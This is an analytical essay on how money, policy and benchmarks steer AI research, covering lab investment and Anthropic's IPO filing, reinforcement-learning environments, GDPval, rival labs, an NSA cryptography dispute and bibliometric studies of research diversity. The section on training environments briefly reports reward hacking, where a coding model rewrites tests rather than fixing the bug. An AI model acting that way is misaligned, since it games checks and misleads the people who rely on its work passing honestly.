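Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of data on the field, found that private investment in generative AI grew about eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, and reached $33.9 billion in 2024. Generative AI, which produces text, images and similar content, still received only a little over a fifth of all private AI investment in 2024. But the index counts investment deals, so it excludes what companies such as Google and Microsoft spend on their own models. According to the OECD, AI companies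 of all kinds received about 61% of the world's venture capital in 2025, roughly twice their share in 2022.

The largest sums go into buildings and chips. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, put the combined 2025 spending of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $380 billion and the expected figure for 2026 at $650 billion. They describe the 2025 figure as spending on AI tools, but this overstates AI spending because the four companies' capital budgets also pay for data centres that run ordinary websites and, in Amazon's case, for warehouses.

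### Money promised and money spent

In early 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. It called the sum "committed capital", but some of it was conditional. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion but to pay only $15 billion at first, with the rest depending on conditions. OpenAI's spending plans were even less firm. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of about $1.4 trillion in computing commitments over eight years. A few months later the company told investors to expect spending of about $600 billion by 2030.

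Anthropic's accounts allow a closer comparison, because it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Anthropic spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment in those six months, since it rents most of its computing power. In the second quarter it paid $5.6 billion for computing and took in $11.6 billion. Its contracts for future computing came to $630 billion, and it could not cancel about 70% of that, or $441 billion.

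Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds up the commitments differently and gets roughly $800 billion. He also calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, while Tully puts its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion. By either figure, the company had used up less than $20 billion of its investors' money. Most of the headline $630 billion has therefore not been spent, but it is still a real obligation. At the third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion that Mowshowitz reports, $441 billion is more than six years of sales.

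Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers may influence its research more than its shareholders do. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the directors. The law also requires Anthropic to balance its stockholders' interests against a public purpose. Outside investors therefore can't use their votes to force more profitable research. But Anthropic has to pay its suppliers whether or not it uses the capacity, so it needs large sales of some product.

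### From coding customers to the next model

A company with a general-purpose model must decide which of its abilities to improve. Coding is the best-documented case.

Anthropic released Claude Code, a program that writes, tests and corrects software, as a preview in February 2025. The company's run-rate revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026. Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, attributes the rise mainly to business customers and Claude Code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* also cites demand for coding. By contrast, business users who don't write code spent less than $75 a month on average, according to the IPO filing (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic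 IPO filing says*).

Coding's exact share of sales is harder to establish. PitchBook (2026) put Claude Code's recurring revenue at $2.5 billion a year, only about 5% of $47 billion. The two figures may come from different months, and the smaller one presumably excludes revenue from companies that buy access to Claude to build their own coding tools. PitchBook also put Claude Code's share of the business market for AI coding at 54%.

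Laboratories use reinforcement learning to train models to meet this kind of demand. A model tries a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The task needs an "environment", a simulated workplace with a way to grade the result. For coding, this might be a copy of a real program with a bug. The model edits the program, the environment runs tests, and the model gets a reward if they pass.

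For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that sell environments. Maths and coding tasks came first, and demand was growing for office tasks such as updating customer records in Salesforce, filing reports and editing spreadsheets. The interviewees worried most about "reward hacking", in which a model satisfies the grader without doing the job. For example, a coding model might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the fault.

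Estimates of the size of this market vary widely. Barber and Denain note that The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that managers at Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the venture capital firm Wing VC, estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and that laboratories' spending would grow three to five times into 2026. If "tens of millions" meant $50 million, fivefold growth would bring it to $250 million. Neither The Information's figure nor Wing VC's comes from audited accounts.

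Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* explains why a laboratory might pay a lot for a single task. If a model attempts the task 64 times and uses 500,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt, the computing costs $480 at $15 per million tokens. Using the task in five training runs costs $2,400, so it would be foolish to save a few hundred dollars by buying a bad task. Mechanize sells such tasks, and its $15 figure looks like a price to customers rather than a laboratory's own cost. At half that figure, the five runs would still cost $1,200, which is enough to support the argument.

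Professionals write many of the tasks and grade the answers. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and bankers for this work, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, or about $550 million a year. Laboratories were also using more computing power for this kind of training. Chip-industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) credited the training with major gains in ability.

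The new model then has to make money quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). A laboratory that stopped improving the abilities its customers pay for could lose most of its sales within a year.

Nobody outside the companies can trace a particular payment from a coding customer to a training task, so the evidence for a link comes from timing and interviews. Coding also suited AI laboratories because computers can grade it easily and because the laboratories employ many programmers and can use the results themselves. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI.

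Few customers pay for advanced mathematics, yet laboratories trained models on it early, probably because answers are easy to check. Code is also easy to check, so revenue can't be the whole reason for the emphasis on coding. The later move into Salesforce and spreadsheet tasks is better evidence that customers influence what laboratories develop, since that work is harder to grade and of little scientific interest.

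### Tests built from paid work

In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a benchmark named after gross domestic product. OpenAI began with nine sectors that each produced more than 5% of American GDP. From each sector it chose the occupations with the largest total wages among those done mostly on computers. This gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and software developers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief or a plan for a patient's care.

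Other professionals compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. When the benchmark came out, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose work they judged at least as good as the expert's in 47.6% of tasks. By December OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for its GPT-5.2.

GDPval resembles Nilsson's "employment test", except that a system gets credit for doing part of a job. Each task comes with full instructions and the model gets one attempt, whereas much professional work consists of finding out what the client wants.

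GDPval also puts the profit claim into practice by selecting occupations according to their total wages. Suppose a million American analysts earn $100,000 each and ten million farmers in a poor country earn $1,000 each. The analysts' wages total $100 billion and the farmers' $10 billion, so a test that ranks occupations by total wages would favour the analysts even if it covered both countries, and GDPval covers only the United States. A laboratory that improved its GDPval score would gain useful abilities, but the score would give it no reason to develop the farming adviser that speaks a poor community's language.

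### What critics say is starved

Chollet made his remark about OpenAI setting back AGI in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His reasons were that OpenAI had led other laboratories to stop publishing their best research and that the excitement over LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He recalled that in 2015 or 2016 far fewer people worked on AI but progress was faster, because they explored more directions. He did not give budgets or say how he measured progress.

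Six months later OpenAI's o3, an LLM with extra training in reasoning, scored about 76% on Chollet's puzzle test. GPT-4o had scored 5%. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough, though he did not consider o3 an AGI. He had doubted that concentrated work on LLMs could produce this kind of progress.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, spoke to the same podcaster in September 2025. He objected to LLMs mainly on scientific grounds, arguing that they imitate what people say, have no real goals and do not learn from the consequences of their actions. He also said that the field was prone to bandwagons and fashions and so lost track of basic questions. This second complaint is more about researchers imitating one another than about money, although others have quoted him as evidence that nobody will pay for basic research.

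The third witness, Andrej Karpathy, provides weaker evidence. He helped found OpenAI, returned in 2023 and left a year later. According to a second-hand story, he had wanted to do fundamental research while the company wanted products. When he left, he wrote that he was not leaving because of any particular event or disagreement. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, he accused the industry of overselling its AI agents and suggested that companies might be doing so to raise money. Neither statement shows that OpenAI refused to fund his research.

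AI laboratories spend more on research than a focus on their products would suggest. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on running models for users. Most of the research computing went on experiments and other work rather than the final training of released models. But nearly all of these experiments may have concerned LLMs, so the estimate is better evidence against the claim that companies neglect research than against the route claim.

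### The new rivals

Several laboratories pursuing other approaches each raised $1 billion or more in 2026. World Labs, which Fei-Fei Li founded to build models of three-dimensional space, raised $1 billion in February. LeCun's AMI raised $1.03 billion in March. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion in April for Ineffable Intelligence, which is pursuing reinforcement learning from experience instead of learning from human text.

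Investors also backed smaller departures from the usual methods. In late 2025 Inception raised $50 million for text diffusion, and Unconventional AI raised $475 million for computers that imitate the brain's efficiency. Unconventional AI is one of the few companies with enough money to build different hardware, which would be useful if the hardware lottery has favoured the wrong ideas.

Whether such work is underfunded depends on the comparison. World Labs, AMI and Ineffable Intelligence together raised about $3.1 billion, less than 2% of the $187 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic raised in their latest large rounds ($65 billion of it by Anthropic). But each of the three companies raised more than seven times what OpenAI ever received in donations. Experiments cost more now than in 2016, but a billion dollars should be enough to fund the critical mass of researchers that Kortum thought an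 alternative would need.

The money went to people who were already famous. Investors had few results by which to judge the new companies, and a little-known researcher with an equally good idea would probably not have raised a billion dollars. Herd behaviour could therefore help an alternative if investors copy one another in backing its famous founder.

These laboratories all rely on neural networks, and none has gone back to the symbolic AI of the 1970s or to the cognitive architectures that Voss and Jovanović favour. Their funding has therefore diversified research much more within deep learning than outside it.

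### Pay and computing power

Companies can also change the direction of research by hiring researchers who would otherwise have chosen their own problems. Schneier and Sanders report that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years. They cite a 2025 study by Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues, who fitted a model to data from nearly seven million papers. Highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move to industry in the following year as ten-year veterans with average citations.

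That ratio compares two extremes and does not show how many people left. It would hold even if only one in 100 of the young stars and one in 10,000 of the veterans moved each year. Nur Ahmed and colleagues give more direct figures in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023). About 70% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

Companies attract researchers with computing power as well as pay. Ahmed and colleagues also found that in 2021 industry's largest models were on average 29 times the size of those from universities. A researcher who wants to know whether an idea works at full scale may have to join a company even if the salary is the same. Researchers who can test their theories on a desktop computer are freer to stay at a university than those who need thousands of chips.

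Schneier and Sanders cite evidence that researchers accept salaries about 20% lower in industrial jobs that allow them to publish than in similar jobs that forbid it. They want universities to compete on intellectual freedom, and they praise Apertus, an LLM that Swiss public institutions built with open data and code. Apertus is a public alternative to the companies' models, but it takes the same technical approach.

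### What governments now support

American policy has pursued several different aims. In 2018 DARPA announced $2 billion for its AI Next campaign, partly to develop machines that could reason and understand context, which it regarded as a step beyond the deep learning of the day. In 2024 the National Science Foundation (NSF) began a pilot scheme to give academics access to computing power. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended research into new paradigms for AI. The same month the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to adapt their general-purpose models for defence. The companies might receive much less than the maximum.

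The administration also asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget for 2026 from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion while protecting its work on AI. The request shows that officials preferred AI to other research, but Congress provided about $8.75 billion. That budget covers fields from astronomy to economics, yet it is little more than 1% of what four technology companies expected to spend in 2026.

China's government appears to spread its support more widely. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), a study led by William Hannas at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that leading Chinese scientists doubted that LLMs alone would lead to general intelligence. It found that the state was also supporting other routes, including brain-inspired systems and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in a physical or simulated world.

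One example is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which Zhu Songchun has directed since it was founded in 2020. Zhu thinks a general intelligence should learn many tasks from little data, and in 2024 the institute presented Tong Tong, a simulated child who tidies up and explores a virtual home. The CSET analysts relied on research papers, official plans and scientists' statements, which are good evidence of what China intends to support but weaker evidence of how much it spends. Chinese companies have meanwhile invested heavily in LLMs, and police contracts for facial recognition show that the state also buys narrow systems.

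### A request to stop

Governments may also try to hold a capability back. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two results. The company's researchers used a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. They also found a new attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but it works only on a version that scrambles data in fewer rounds than the real one. Neither result threatened systems in use.

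In early December *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the newspaper's unnamed sources said the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported a request from the Trump administration, and said it was unclear whether all the laboratories had complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

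In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the two companies confirmed that researchers at each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that both companies had reported them to the government. The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They defended the research, arguing that defenders need to learn of weaknesses early and that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries. They did not announce a pause. Three days after the statement, the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for one, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

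Whether the agency made the request therefore remains in dispute, and nobody has published the wording. If it did, the case shows how hard it is to hold back one ability of a general system. DARPA could end its work on speech recognition by not funding it, but a model that is good at mathematics in general may be good at breaking ciphers even if nobody trained it for that. Officials can ask researchers not to use the model this way, and companies can block customers who try, but neither removes the ability.

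### Herd behaviour or a response to results

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of imminent AGI keeps investment flowing regardless of the state of the science. AGI is always said to be near but is never quite defined, so disappointing products can't discredit it, and each company can tell its backers that a rival will get there first. The institute cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. It also compares the boom with DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which grew out of similar promises and fears of a foreign rival.

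Some of the record supports this reading. Microsoft invested its first billion in OpenAI six months before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws, although it may have seen unpublished results. In 2025, investors valued Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, at about $32 billion when it had no product and had published almost nothing on its methods.

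The survey is less damaging to investors than it looks, because a company can earn a good return from an LLM that never becomes an AGI. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in six months from models that few people would call AGI. Unlike Strategic Computing, it had customers who paid with their own money, could see whether the product worked, and could switch to a competitor fairly easily. Some of them probably bought AI because other firms did, but according to Tully, more than 11,900 businesses were each bringing Anthropic over $100,000 a year.

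Scientific results are another check, because whether a proof is correct does not depend on investors' enthusiasm. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a general-purpose reasoning model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The proof for the Navier–Stokes equations also came from an internal model, and the attacks on HAWK and AES came from a model that Anthropic had not built for cryptography. Mathematicians had worked on some of these questions for decades without answering them.

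These results make it hard to argue that investors backed general-purpose models only because others had, but they don't show that the money was divided well. Investors were comparing LLMs that had received tens of billions of dollars with alternatives that had received a few million. On that evidence, a sensible investor would prefer LLMs even if an equally well-funded alternative would have done better. By December 2026, World Labs, AMI and Ineffable Intelligence had held their billion dollars for less than a year, too short a time to tell whether well-funded alternatives would do better.

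## Counting papers: whether AI research has narrowed

Investment records can show that a company put billions into LLMs, but they miss the thousands of researchers elsewhere who may be working on something different. Published papers cover far more people, and each includes a summary of the work. If the route claim is right and researchers neglect alternatives to the dominant approach, their papers should have become more alike.

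### How to measure a field's diversity

Nobody can read a hundred thousand papers, so researchers use software to sort them. A topic model finds words that often appear together in abstracts, the short summaries at the top of papers. If "patient", "clinical" and "healthcare" often occur in the same abstracts, the model groups them into a topic, which a person reading the list can recognize as medicine. The model then estimates how much of each abstract belongs to each topic. A paper on reading brain scans with a neural network might be 60% medical imaging and 40% neural networks. Averaging these figures over a year's papers gives each topic's share of the field.

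Thematic diversity depends on how many topics a field covers, how evenly its papers divide among them, and how unlike one another the topics are. The Rao-Stirling index combines all three:

D = Σ pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ, over all pairs of different topics i and j.

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the two topics' shares, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, from 0 for identical topics to 1 for completely different ones. Each pair counts twice, once in each order.

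Suppose a field has two topics at distance 1. If each has half the papers, the index is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If one has 90% and the other 10%, it is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.18. When every distance is 1, the index is the chance that two papers picked at random are about different topics. The index is lower when topics are closer together, so for two equally popular topics at distance 0.2, perhaps two ways of training the same kind of network, the index is 0.1.

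Researchers usually estimate the distance between two topics from how often they occur in the same papers. This is sensible, but when people start to combine two topics, the estimated distance between them shrinks and measured diversity falls, even if the combination is new and useful.

### What papers showed up to 2020

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) applied these methods to arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They downloaded all 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020, on every subject, and picked out those on AI. About 89,000 were in the site's main AI categories, and they added others whose abstracts used unusually many AI terms. Their topic model found 750 topics. They discarded 193, mostly stock phrases such as "found initial investigated", which left about 560.

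The study measured diversity using balance, the Weitzman measure and the Rao-Stirling index, and calculated each in three ways. Balance depends only on how evenly papers are divided among topics. The Weitzman measure is calculated by arranging topics in a tree, with similar topics on neighbouring branches, and adding up the distances. It doesn't take into account how many papers each topic has, so a field with 98% of its papers on one topic could still score well if the other 2% covered a wide range of unrelated subjects.

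Balance and the Rao-Stirling index both rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning spread to new uses, then levelled off from 2017. The Weitzman measure rose earlier and more smoothly, then mostly flattened too. One version of it fell in 2020, possibly because the data covered only eight months of that year.

So AI research had stopped widening, but it had not clearly narrowed. Klinger and his co-authors wrote that diversity had stagnated and "perhaps even started to decline". The size of the changes is hard to judge because they rescaled each measure around its own average to compare the measures. Their charts show when diversity rose, but not whether it rose by 5% or 50%.

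The evidence for when diversity stopped growing is stronger. The researchers repeated the analysis with a wider definition of AI based on citations, with a different topic model, and with exactly 1,000 papers from each year, so that the large number of recent papers could not determine which topics the model found. They ran each test 20 times with varying numbers of topics. Diversity generally rose until the middle of the decade and then levelled off, and in some versions it fell. Some of the Weitzman results again differed.

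They also compared papers that had at least one company author with the rest. They drew 1,000 papers published after 2015 at random from each group and repeated this 30 times. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies did relatively more work on recommendation systems, advertising, graphics chips and deep reinforcement learning. Other researchers did more on medical scans, epidemics, law and ethics. This fits the profit claim, since companies concentrated on subjects close to their products.

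The difference was weaker between individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared the diversity of AI research from 2018 to 2020 at 188 organisations that had each produced at least 75 AI papers, adjusting for how much each published. Companies' research was narrower in eight of nine versions of the analysis, but the gap was clearly larger than chance would produce in only two. Nine further versions gave each organisation its own baseline, but these can't isolate the effect of being a company because no organisation in the model changes from a university into a company.

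Both comparisons could be right if a typical company covers nearly as many topics as a university of similar output, but companies resemble one another more than universities do. Prestige may also matter. MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley were among the narrowest organisations for their size, along with Google and Microsoft, though these estimates were very rough. The four universities were also among the companies' most frequent collaborators.

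The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an essay on the study, points out that the study can't show that companies caused the stagnation. The essay adds that concentration might save researchers from wasting effort on dead ends, which is Arrow's argument for dropping the less promising lines of research as results come in. The essay answers that an investor who can't predict returns shouldn't put everything into one asset, which is a reason to keep some alternatives but doesn't determine how many.

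### The surge in language models

Klinger's data stopped more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) counted topics in 80,814 papers that five leading conferences accepted from 2017 to 2025. The conferences were ACL for language, CVPR for computer vision, and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS for machine learning in general. They used software that picks keywords from a paper's title and any author-supplied keywords, rather than a topic model.

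Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". The number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. The conferences also grew, from 8,733 papers in 2022 to 19,800 in 2025, but the share with such a keyword still rose from under 4% to about 19%.

The same study also gives a figure of only about 1,296 for 2025, or less than 7% of papers. This figure counts only the label "large language models", while the larger one includes any keyword that contains "language model", such as "pre-trained language models". The study's ranking of topics lists "large language model" and "large language models" separately, so the smaller figure leaves out much of what most people would call LLM research.

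Topics can be compared only if their papers are counted the same way. If each topic includes its variants, conferences accepted about three language-model papers in 2025 for every one on reinforcement learning. If each topic is counted by a single label, the ratio was about two to one. The number of reinforcement learning papers rose from 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, slightly faster than the conferences grew, so the topic's share stayed at about 6%.

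Diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise, took off alongside language models, growing from about 128 papers in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Other alternatives remained tiny. World models, the approach LeCun left Meta to pursue, had 40 papers in 2025, and state-space models, which compete with transformers, had 42. Each made up about 0.2% of the total, despite roughly quadrupling in a year. These figures are the most direct support for the route claim, but they come from narrow labels and probably miss related work.

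Khanbayov and Kurban did not calculate a diversity index, but a rough estimate shows how much one might change. If 19% of papers concern language models, the chance that two papers picked at random both do is about 1 in 28. In 2022 it was less than 1 in 650. If every other topic stayed small and all distances between topics were 1, the Rao-Stirling index would fall only from about 0.998 to 0.965. A field can therefore score as very diverse even when one topic is far larger than any other.

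The surge affected conferences differently. At ACL, the five largest topics took a growing share of papers, and the number of papers on some older tasks levelled off or fell. One such task was coreference resolution, working out whom a word like "she" refers to. At NeurIPS, the largest of the five conferences, established subjects such as optimisation lost share but still produced many papers, and the number of papers on reinforcement learning kept increasing, to 505 in 2025. A topic that goes from 100 papers out of 1,000 to 150 out of 3,000 loses half its share even though it has 50 more papers.

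For middle-sized topics, the measured trend can depend on the method. Khanbayov and Kurban found steady growth in work on graph neural networks, which handle data such as molecules and social networks. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which grouped papers by meaning, describes the same area as relatively flat or declining between 2020 and 2025.

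### What a label hides

A researcher working on translation in 2019 would probably have used the keyword "neural machine translation". One working on the same problem in 2025 may well use an LLM and put that in the title instead. When researchers adopt a general-purpose system, a count of methods will show narrowing even if they apply the system to a wider range of problems than before. The 3,720 papers could include work on medicine, law, robots and mathematics, but the keyword alone doesn't show how many papers address each.

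Papers can also look more alike than they are. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compared the terms used in papers from several sciences before and after LLMs became available. Physics and mathematics stayed about as diverse as before. Health and life sciences seemed to narrow sharply after 2022, but much of this narrowing disappeared once the researchers removed 105 stock phrases, because the papers had become more alike in format than in subject. Computer science was the one apparent exception, which the study attributes to researchers converging on areas such as deep learning and generative AI.

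None of these counts includes research that companies keep to themselves. Klinger and colleagues accepted this limit for 2020, but it matters more now if Chollet is right that OpenAI led other laboratories to stop publishing their best work. Most of the missing research is probably about LLMs, since companies sell them, so counts of published papers may understate the concentration. But the counts would also miss a secret project on something quite different. Counts of conference papers also leave out rejected work, so if reviewers prefer fashionable subjects, researchers may be trying more alternatives than appear in the proceedings.

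### Predicting the next surge

Khanbayov and Kurban tested whether anyone could have seen these surges coming. They flagged a topic if it met four conditions:

- it had first reached three papers a year within the previous three years
- it had grown at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years
- it had appeared at three or more of the five conferences
- it had between 5 and 300 papers a year

They applied this rule to 223 topics as of 2022 and flagged 71. Of those, 19 at least tripled their 2022 count in some year up to 2025, so the rule was right 27% of the time. Thirty of the 223 topics tripled, and the rule caught 63% of them. Picking topics at random would have been right 13.5% of the time.

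Doubling the odds is useful, but the test was easier than it looks. Khanbayov and Kurban set the thresholds using data up to 2021, but they chose the criteria after studying five surges. One of these, the LLM surge, happened mainly in the years they then used for testing. The conferences also grew 2.3-fold between 2022 and 2025, so the number of papers on a topic could triple while the topic's share of all papers rose by only about a third.

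The rule also does not distinguish fashion from merit, since either can make a topic spread. Most of the strongest candidates in the 2025 data are branches of LLM research, such as AI agents, reasoning and LLMs that handle images, though the list also includes world models.

### Language researchers change conferences

Counts for a group of conferences can also change because researchers start publishing elsewhere. In *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026), David Jurgens of the University of Michigan studied where researchers publish work on natural language processing (NLP), the use of computers to handle human language. He used a language model to classify 141,710 papers from 2010 to 2026 by title and abstract, and it labeled 63,132 of them as NLP. He checked 402 of these decisions by hand and found that the model was accurate overall but labeled somewhat too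 many papers from general machine-learning conferences as NLP.

Jurgens then followed 4,181 established language researchers. Until 2020, between 76% and 80% of their papers appeared in language conferences and journals. By 2025 that share had fallen to 63%, while the share at general machine-learning conferences had risen to 31%, from about 4% in 2015.

Much of the change took place within the language conferences. Between 2015–2020 and 2021–2026, the share of the average researcher's papers that appeared in these conferences' main programmes fell by 19.2 percentage points. The share in "Findings", a second tier of accepted papers that began in 2020, rose by 14.8 points, and the share at general machine-learning conferences rose by 8.6. Newcomers also moved away from language venues. Among those who started in 2019, 84% published most of their first three papers at language venues, compared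 with 74% of those who started in 2024.

These researchers might have changed topics, or they might have sent the same kind of work to different conferences. Using broad subject categories, Jurgens attributed 58% of the general conferences' gain to researchers sending the same kind of work there. But about 74% of the papers fell into a single category, "Artificial Intelligence", so the method could easily miss a change of topic. When he used finer categories, researchers who had moved had changed topics more than those who had stayed. He also estimated that similar papers attract more citations at general conferences, which would give researchers a reason to move regardless of their topic.

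Papers moving between conferences may account for part of the surge in language model papers. Khanbayov and Kurban counted papers at ACL but not at EMNLP, another large language conference, so a paper that would once have gone to EMNLP and now goes to ICLR adds to their total without adding any research. Moves on the scale that Jurgens found are too small to explain a more than tenfold rise on their own. The moves also bring together groups that used to review papers separately, and Zollman's models suggest that some separation can help when evidence is scarce.

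### A few shared datasets

Researchers can also converge on the same tests. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a typical benchmark consists of a problem, a dataset with separate parts for training and testing, a scoring method, and a public ranking. In one famous example, programs have to recognise handwritten digits.

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examined which datasets researchers used for 133 tasks, such as recognising faces, between 2015 and 2020, using records from Papers With Code, a website that catalogued papers and their datasets. It measured how concentrated dataset use was with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The coefficient is 0 when researchers on a task use every dataset equally often and 1 when they all use the same one.

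After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 over the period. By 2020 the median task scored 0.60. If researchers use a task's four datasets 40 times in all, the coefficient is 0.5 when one dataset gets 25 of those uses and the others get 5 each. It is 0.6 when one gets 28 and the others get 4 each. The rise was real but fairly modest. It was smaller for language tasks, whose researchers also made and used more datasets of their own.

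Many researchers tested their work on datasets made for other tasks. In more than half of the tasks, these borrowed datasets made up at least 57.8% of dataset use. Only 7.5% of papers on generating images used a dataset designed for that purpose. Datasets from twelve institutions, most of them Western, accounted for over half of all use.

By funding datasets, companies and governments can influence which capabilities improve without paying the researchers who improve them. Four of the eight leading face recognition datasets had no funders other than companies, the US military or the Chinese government, and these four accounted for a third of all use. If a dataset contains few dark-skinned faces, a system can rank highly on it while working badly for dark-skinned people.

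Koch and colleagues acknowledge good reasons to share datasets. Some datasets are too expensive for most universities to build, and a test becomes trustworthy only after many people have used it. Sharing a dataset is also different from sharing a method, since researchers can try many methods on the same test.

### Whether benchmarks produced a monoculture

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that benchmarks eventually reduced the number of rival methods. They conducted 45 interviews, some with the government officials who introduced benchmarks to AI, and searched archives. They also traced five approaches to AI through 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018.

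According to this account, early AI researchers belonged to rival schools that disagreed about what intelligence was and had no agreed way to settle it. The shared tests that DARPA introduced in the 1980s replaced this debate with a single measure, accuracy. Accuracy mattered much more than whether anyone could explain a program's answers or how much computing it needed.

This arrangement favoured any method whose accuracy kept rising with more data and computing power. When both became plentiful, deep learning gained the most. Technology companies, which had the most of both, began to replace the government as the main outside influence on the field. Other methods looked worse on the only measure that mattered, and Koch and Peterson conclude that deep learning grew at the expense of research on them.

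The sequence of events is convincing, but it is harder to show that benchmarks were decisive. *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) complained of a "hyper-focus on benchmark data sets" before the deep-learning boom, and quoted a similar complaint from 1992. Benchmarks were therefore already popular for two decades while machine-learning researchers used many different methods. Koch and Peterson's explanation also depends on the growth of data and computing, which might have been enough by itself.

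They also attribute deep learning's success to data and computing power rather than to any major intellectual advance. But a method's ability to keep improving with more of both is a real merit.

Koch and Peterson see benefits in benchmarking. They write that the field made its most dramatic progress largely because it let outsiders set its agenda. Newcomers, for example, could contribute without first mastering a theory of intelligence.

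*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* defends benchmarks as "the mistake that made machine learning". The researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson credits them with helping a neglected approach win acceptance. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), he recalls that deep learning once carried a stigma, and that it took striking results on a test everybody understood to change people's minds. He thinks the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning without tests such as ImageNet.

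Both accounts can be right. A benchmark helps an outsider approach that can already win on it, as neural networks could in 2012. It does little for an approach that needs ten more years of work to score well, or one whose advantages the score doesn't measure.

Benchmarks may also help explain both the old complaint about narrow AI and the newer one about LLMs. Separate tests for speech, translation and vision encouraged researchers to specialise, which is what Goertzel and Thórisson objected to. As the same family of methods kept winning, specialists in different tasks came to use similar networks, which made it easier to combine the tasks in one system. This could have helped produce both general-purpose systems and the concentration on one way of building them.

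Critics disagree about what to do instead. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should judge papers by their ideas and design experiments to test each idea, rather than reward small gains in a ranking. This would help unfinished approaches, but funders would again have no simple way to tell which projects were working. The OECD essay suggests new benchmarks that take account of deep learning's weaknesses, such as its energy use.

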